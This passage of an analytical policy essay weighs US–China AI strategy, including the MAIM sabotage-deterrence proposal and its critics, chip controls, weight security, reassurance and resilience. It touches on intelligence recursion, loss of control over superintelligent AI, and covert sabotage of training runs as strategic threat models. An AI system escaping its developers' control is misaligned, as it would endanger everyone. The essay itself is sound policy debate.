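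Matching tools to adversaries should remove much of the conflict between the aims. If the threat of sabotage stops China from making a bid for dominance, Washington doesn't have to prevent China from having capable AI. American companies then need to protect their model weights from well-funded terrorists and disloyal employees, but not from the best Chinese spies. Hendrycks and colleagues consider security against those spies implausible. Security that strong could take years to achieve, and strict vetting would drive abroad the Chinese nationals who make up more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies. China could help keep dangerous AI from terrorists, much as Russia accepted American help to secure its nuclear and chemical materials after the Soviet Union collapsed.

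The strategy gives up the most ambitious version of American supremacy. It rejects a crash programme to build superintelligence, because rivals would spot it by satellite and attack it, and it accepts a world in which several "responsible states" have AI that could be used as a weapon. It also rejects an unregulated race and a voluntary pause. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a pause would hold, because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it, such as hacking.

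To keep dangerous AI from rogue actors, the paper proposes treating advanced chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need licences and would report every resale. Inspectors would use cameras to check that the chips were still in their racks, and a chip could shut itself down if it was moved to an unauthorised country. Companies would filter dangerous requests and check the identity of scientists who need sensitive knowledge. Instead of licensing developers, the government would test their safeguards and presume them partly liable if someone used their models to cause great harm. Countries would also agree to ban publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.

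These tools also affect adversaries they are not meant for. The paper's example of chip smuggling is a facility in Singapore that secretly sends chips to China, a peer rival. A tracking system able to catch a terrorist's purchase would also catch China's, and Beijing would probably regard it as denial whatever Washington called it.

The paper also overestimates what chip controls can do against rogue actors. It relies on a correlation of more than 95 percent between the computing power used to train a model and the model's test scores. But a rogue actor can download a finished model instead of training one.

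### How would threats of sabotage keep the peace?

Hendrycks and colleagues call their form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Each state would expect its rivals to disable any AI project that looked like a bid for total dominance, so none would attempt one.

The clearest trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research on their own successors. Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of an AI that works as well as a leading researcher and 100 times as fast. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would take a year. An equally advanced rival that started six months later would begin four to five years behind, measured at the old pace.

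If that company were American, China would be in danger whether or not the project succeeded. Americans might lose control of the system, which would threaten everyone, or keep control and be able to dominate China. Chinese leaders could respond in stages. They could begin by spying, then secretly corrupt the training or make chips fail more often, then openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply. After that they could use missiles, and finally threaten other targets. The paper lists the theft of model weights among the early, covert steps, because a rival with a copy is no longer so far behind.

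The data centres would be hard to protect. Building them deep underground would take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and saboteurs could strike during construction. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree not to fortify them, as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences so that each remained vulnerable. They also want data centres far from cities, a shared understanding of how each side would escalate, and inspections by AI systems that would report only whether a site was following the rules. They see the standoff as a way to gain time for such agreements and do not expect it to last for decades.

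### Can sabotage be timed, seen and limited?

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the think tank RAND wrote an early critique, which Mazarr restates in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They doubt that a government could tell when to attack. A missile launch is unmistakable, but a company can hand a little more of its research to AI every month, and no particular month would clearly justify a war. Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence on seven conditions in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. They conclude that MAIM lacks four, including a clear red line, and may lack the other three.

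Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a huge fleet of AIs designing the next generation without human help is a usable red line. They expect the fleet to need months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to respond. They add that a threat can work without a precise line. American generals have said they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and rivals seem unwilling to test how devastating it would have to be. But a company's gradual shift from human to AI researchers is much easier to miss or explain away than a cyberattack that shuts down the power grid.

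A government would also need to know what was happening inside a rival's laboratories. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than supporters of MAIM admit. Suppose, as an invented example, that a rival is making a bid for dominance in 5 of every 100 cases, and that spies detect 90 percent of real bids but also raise a false alarm in 10 percent of the other cases. They would raise 14 alarms, 9 or 10 of them false. A government that acted on every alarm would usually be attacking a project that posed no such threat. Rehman and his co-authors feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

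Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor intelligence would be just as dangerous in a race without MAIM, and that their plan at least includes inspections and talks. The race does create much of the danger, but leaders who have publicly promised to sabotage a bid for dominance will find it harder to ignore a doubtful warning.

Sabotage might also fail, or lead to a wider war. The RAND critics think neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the American nuclear policy of 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China would be taking a great risk even if it used only cyberattacks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that modern AI depends on a few enormous data centres and a fragile supply of chips. They also say MAIM can deter even if nobody can prove who carried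 out an attack. This fits poorly with their hope that early, limited attacks will warn a rival that it has crossed a line, because a company whose training run keeps failing may blame its own engineers and not realise it was attacked.

*Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, a research institute that worries about loss of control over AI, lists several conditions for deterrence, including that the threat must outweigh what the other side could gain by ignoring it. Rehman and his co-authors doubt that it would, because a country loses its AI programme whether it halts the programme itself or suffers a successful attack, so it may as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja reasonably reply that they want a rival to give up only the most dangerous methods. A country that did so could keep its ordinary AI industry, which an attack on its data centres would damage.

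Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, puts numbers on the argument. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and if that happens, a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down. The chance of all three happening is about 25 percent. The figures are one person's judgement, but a strategy that depends on all three steps is clearly less likely to work than any one step is to happen.

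Delaney also shows that MAIM makes it harder to use one security policy for both aims. Americans who want the standoff to work should stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that China can see what American companies are doing and disable a project without firing missiles. Americans who want their country to win should harden the data centres and threaten severe retaliation. Neither group would object to keeping out terrorists, but they disagree about how much more protection to add.

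### Reassurance and resilience

Mazarr proposes almost the reverse of MAIM. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Washington would watch Chinese progress closely, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and spend heavily on resilience, including defences for its own data centres. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so there would be no single moment when one country could take over. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also calls for making the AI industry harder to disrupt, so that a rival gains little by attacking it.

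These plans join the aims more easily than MAIM, because better-protected power grids and data centres help defend against both terrorists and China. They are much less convincing if a recursion suddenly gives one country a huge advantage. Mazarr admits that there is too little trust for promises alone to solve the problem. Chinese leaders who feared such an advantage would see a well-defended American data centre as a place where the United States could gain it.

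Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, call for a "dual-track" policy of competing hard with China while cooperating with it on risks to both countries. They think American export controls have slowed China but cannot stop it from eventually building very powerful AI, so the United States will have to live with a capable rival. They warn that if the United States pursues AI mainly for military supremacy and to stir up dissent in China, the Communist Party may see a threat to its survival. It might then cut corners on safety, speed up plans to invade Taiwan, or build huge data centres faster than the United States can.

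Brundage and Werner would therefore have Washington say that it does not want to overthrow the Chinese government, and support the message with visible acts, such as paying to fix flaws in open-source software used worldwide. Those fixes would make Americans safer whether or not they reassured Beijing, so the idea is one of the most practical in the debate. Brundage and Werner acknowledge that the government cannot simply compete on capabilities and share everything about safety, because the two are closely connected, but they offer no general rule for deciding which findings to share.

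Egan, Michaels and Withers argue in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, that managing risk is itself a way to stay ahead. Their main example is nuclear power. After the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, the United States approved no new reactors for more than 30 years, although Three Mile Island killed nobody. They fear that an AI disaster could turn the public against AI in the same way. They contrast this with aviation, whose early leaders asked for federal regulation because passengers did not trust them. However, rising costs had already led American utilities to cancel many reactors before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, which weakens the nuclear example.

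Egan and colleagues want the government to be able to notice dangers, change policy quickly and respond to incidents. They would put CAISI in charge of assessing AI risks, protect whistleblowers and prepare a plan for mandatory testing in case voluntary arrangements fail. They also want officials to rehearse emergencies with companies and discuss incident response with foreign governments, including adversaries. Seven months later, the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 with a legal tool it had never used in that way, which suggests they were right about the need to prepare.

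They are less persuasive about companies' willingness to go along. They report that Google took three weeks after releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 to publish even a short account of the model's safety, despite an earlier promise to be open. They expect competition between American companies, and with China, to make such delays more common. A policy that helps the industry over twenty years can still lose one company customers this month, so it will probably need rules that bind every developer.

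Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, makes the argument without relying on public opinion. He counts a country's benefit from AI as its gains minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. Suppose one country gains 10 points a year from AI and loses 4 to harm, while a more careful one gains 8 and loses 1. After ten years the careful country is ahead by 70 points to 60, even though its AI was always less productive. The numbers are invented, and the result would not hold if the first country could use its early lead to stop the other from catching up.

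### The main levers compared

The government's tools differ a great deal in how well they serve both aims.

| Lever | Effect on the spread of dangerous AI | Effect on the American lead | Which aim it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securing model weights | Stops thieves from getting a model and removing its safeguards | Protects costly work, though the strictest security slows research | Both, up to a point |
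| Chip controls on China | May delay the next Chinese open-weight model, but barely affects people who download one | Slows Chinese developers, but encourages China to make its own chips | Mainly the lead |
| Restricted access to hosted models | Keeps out many attackers and gives defenders time | Keeps some abilities from China, but loses customers if allies cannot get access | Both if companies select users by their work; limiting spread at the lead's cost if allies are shut out |
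| Open release of a leading model | Gives every attacker a permanent copy | Wins users and engineers abroad | The lead, at the cost of limiting spread |
| Offensive use of AI | Leaves flaws open in shared software and creates tools that others may steal | Gives access to rivals' networks | The lead, at the cost of limiting spread |
| Talks with China | Could stop Chinese companies from publishing the most dangerous weights | Costs little if the talks are narrow, and more if they limit training | Limiting spread, at a cost to the lead that depends on the terms |
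| Resilience | Reduces the harm that a dangerous model can do | Protects the economy and the armed forces | Both |

A government could protect model weights from criminals, patch software and prepare for pandemics without deciding which aim comes first. The most disputed decisions of 2025 and 2026 mostly concerned other measures.

### Where officials still have to choose

MAIM offers no protection when a Chinese company publishes an open-weight model that criminals can use, because the company is not making a bid for dominance and its model may be months behind the best American one. Chip controls and action against distillation can delay publication, but only an agreement with Beijing could prevent it.

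In biology, good design could remove much of the conflict between the two aims. A developer can leave dangerous virology out of the training data and still sell an excellent programming model, so Chinese companies would lose few customers if they were banned from publishing models with expert virology skills. The United States would have to impose the same ban on its own developers, who would not lose much either. A similar ban on hacking ability would make Chinese models much less useful to programmers, and Chinese companies are unlikely to accept that while American companies sell the same ability. The United States therefore has to rely mainly on faster software patching to protect against hacking.

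**Market share.** Hosted models can win most foreign customers with little added danger, but some hospitals and governments want a model on their own machines. Hendrycks and colleagues note that Nvidia's H100 chip already has features for protecting data while the chip is using it, and that chips could require regular permission to keep running. A company might therefore serve many of these customers by installing an encrypted model that works only on approved chips and that the customer cannot copy.

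Determined attackers might still extract it, and a foreign government might not accept a system that Washington could switch off. Students and small companies that want to study or modify a model would be left out. To win these users, an American company would have to publish a model good enough to help criminals too.

Hendrycks and colleagues want American forces to use AI for hacking and to have more ways to sabotage foreign AI projects without missiles. They say an unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone is enough to spy on most AI companies. Keeping such a flaw secret would leave millions of Americans exposed, as the NSA did when it kept quiet about the Windows flaw behind WannaCry.

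The agency could reduce the conflict by reporting flaws in widely used products and keeping secret only those in equipment that few Americans own, such as a Chinese-made cooling system. Disclosure deadlines would also help. But when a rival's laboratory and an American hospital run the same software, officials still have to decide whether exploiting a flaw against the laboratory matters more than fixing it to protect the hospital.

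An agreement to limit the spread of dangerous models requires Beijing to believe that the United States will not use the time under the agreement to make China helpless. The National Institute for Public Policy doubts that arms control suits AI, because AI is a general-purpose technology and countries compete over the chips, factories and people needed to make it. That is a good argument against counting AI systems like missiles, but it does not rule out a narrow promise to keep certain model weights private while the industrial contest continues.

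To help avoid needless alarm, American officials could say that they want to stay ahead in chips and military technology without claiming that they want to dominate the world. Supporters of MAIM have sent a mixed message themselves. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, their article in TIME, describes MAIM as a way to "maintain strategic advantage", which is an odd way to persuade China to accept a system of mutual vulnerability.

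No wording can reconcile the more basic differences. Washington cannot promise never to attack Chinese AI projects, as Mazarr suggests, while threatening to sabotage them, as Hendrycks and colleagues suggest. Pursuing a decisive lead would also give China good reason to distrust any agreement, as "The Manhattan Trap" shows, while keeping a steady lead is easier to combine with talks. Officials who want China's help against rogue actors therefore have to give up hope of ending the contest for good.

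Testing a model before public release takes time, but it need not shorten the US lead by much. If Chinese models are four months behind, a 30-day review would not have to reduce that lead by a quarter, because the company can train its next model during the review and the armed forces could already be trying out the one being tested. The delay mainly costs the company sales and keeps the model from ordinary defenders for a month.

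Protecting the weights can slow research. Suppose strict security slows a company's research by 10 percent, a loss of 1.2 months of progress a year, and that a theft would wipe out a six-month lead. For someone who cares only about the lead, the security is worthwhile if it reduces the yearly chance of theft by more than 20 percentage points. Someone who also fears that the thief will pass the weights on should accept the security for a smaller reduction. These numbers are invented, but companies could estimate real ones.

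Better tools can make security less burdensome, for example by letting researchers run experiments without being able to copy the weights. Keeping out Chinese intelligence would be much harder. Strict vetting would drive away Chinese researchers, and officials who want both the strictest security and the fastest progress would have to replace them.
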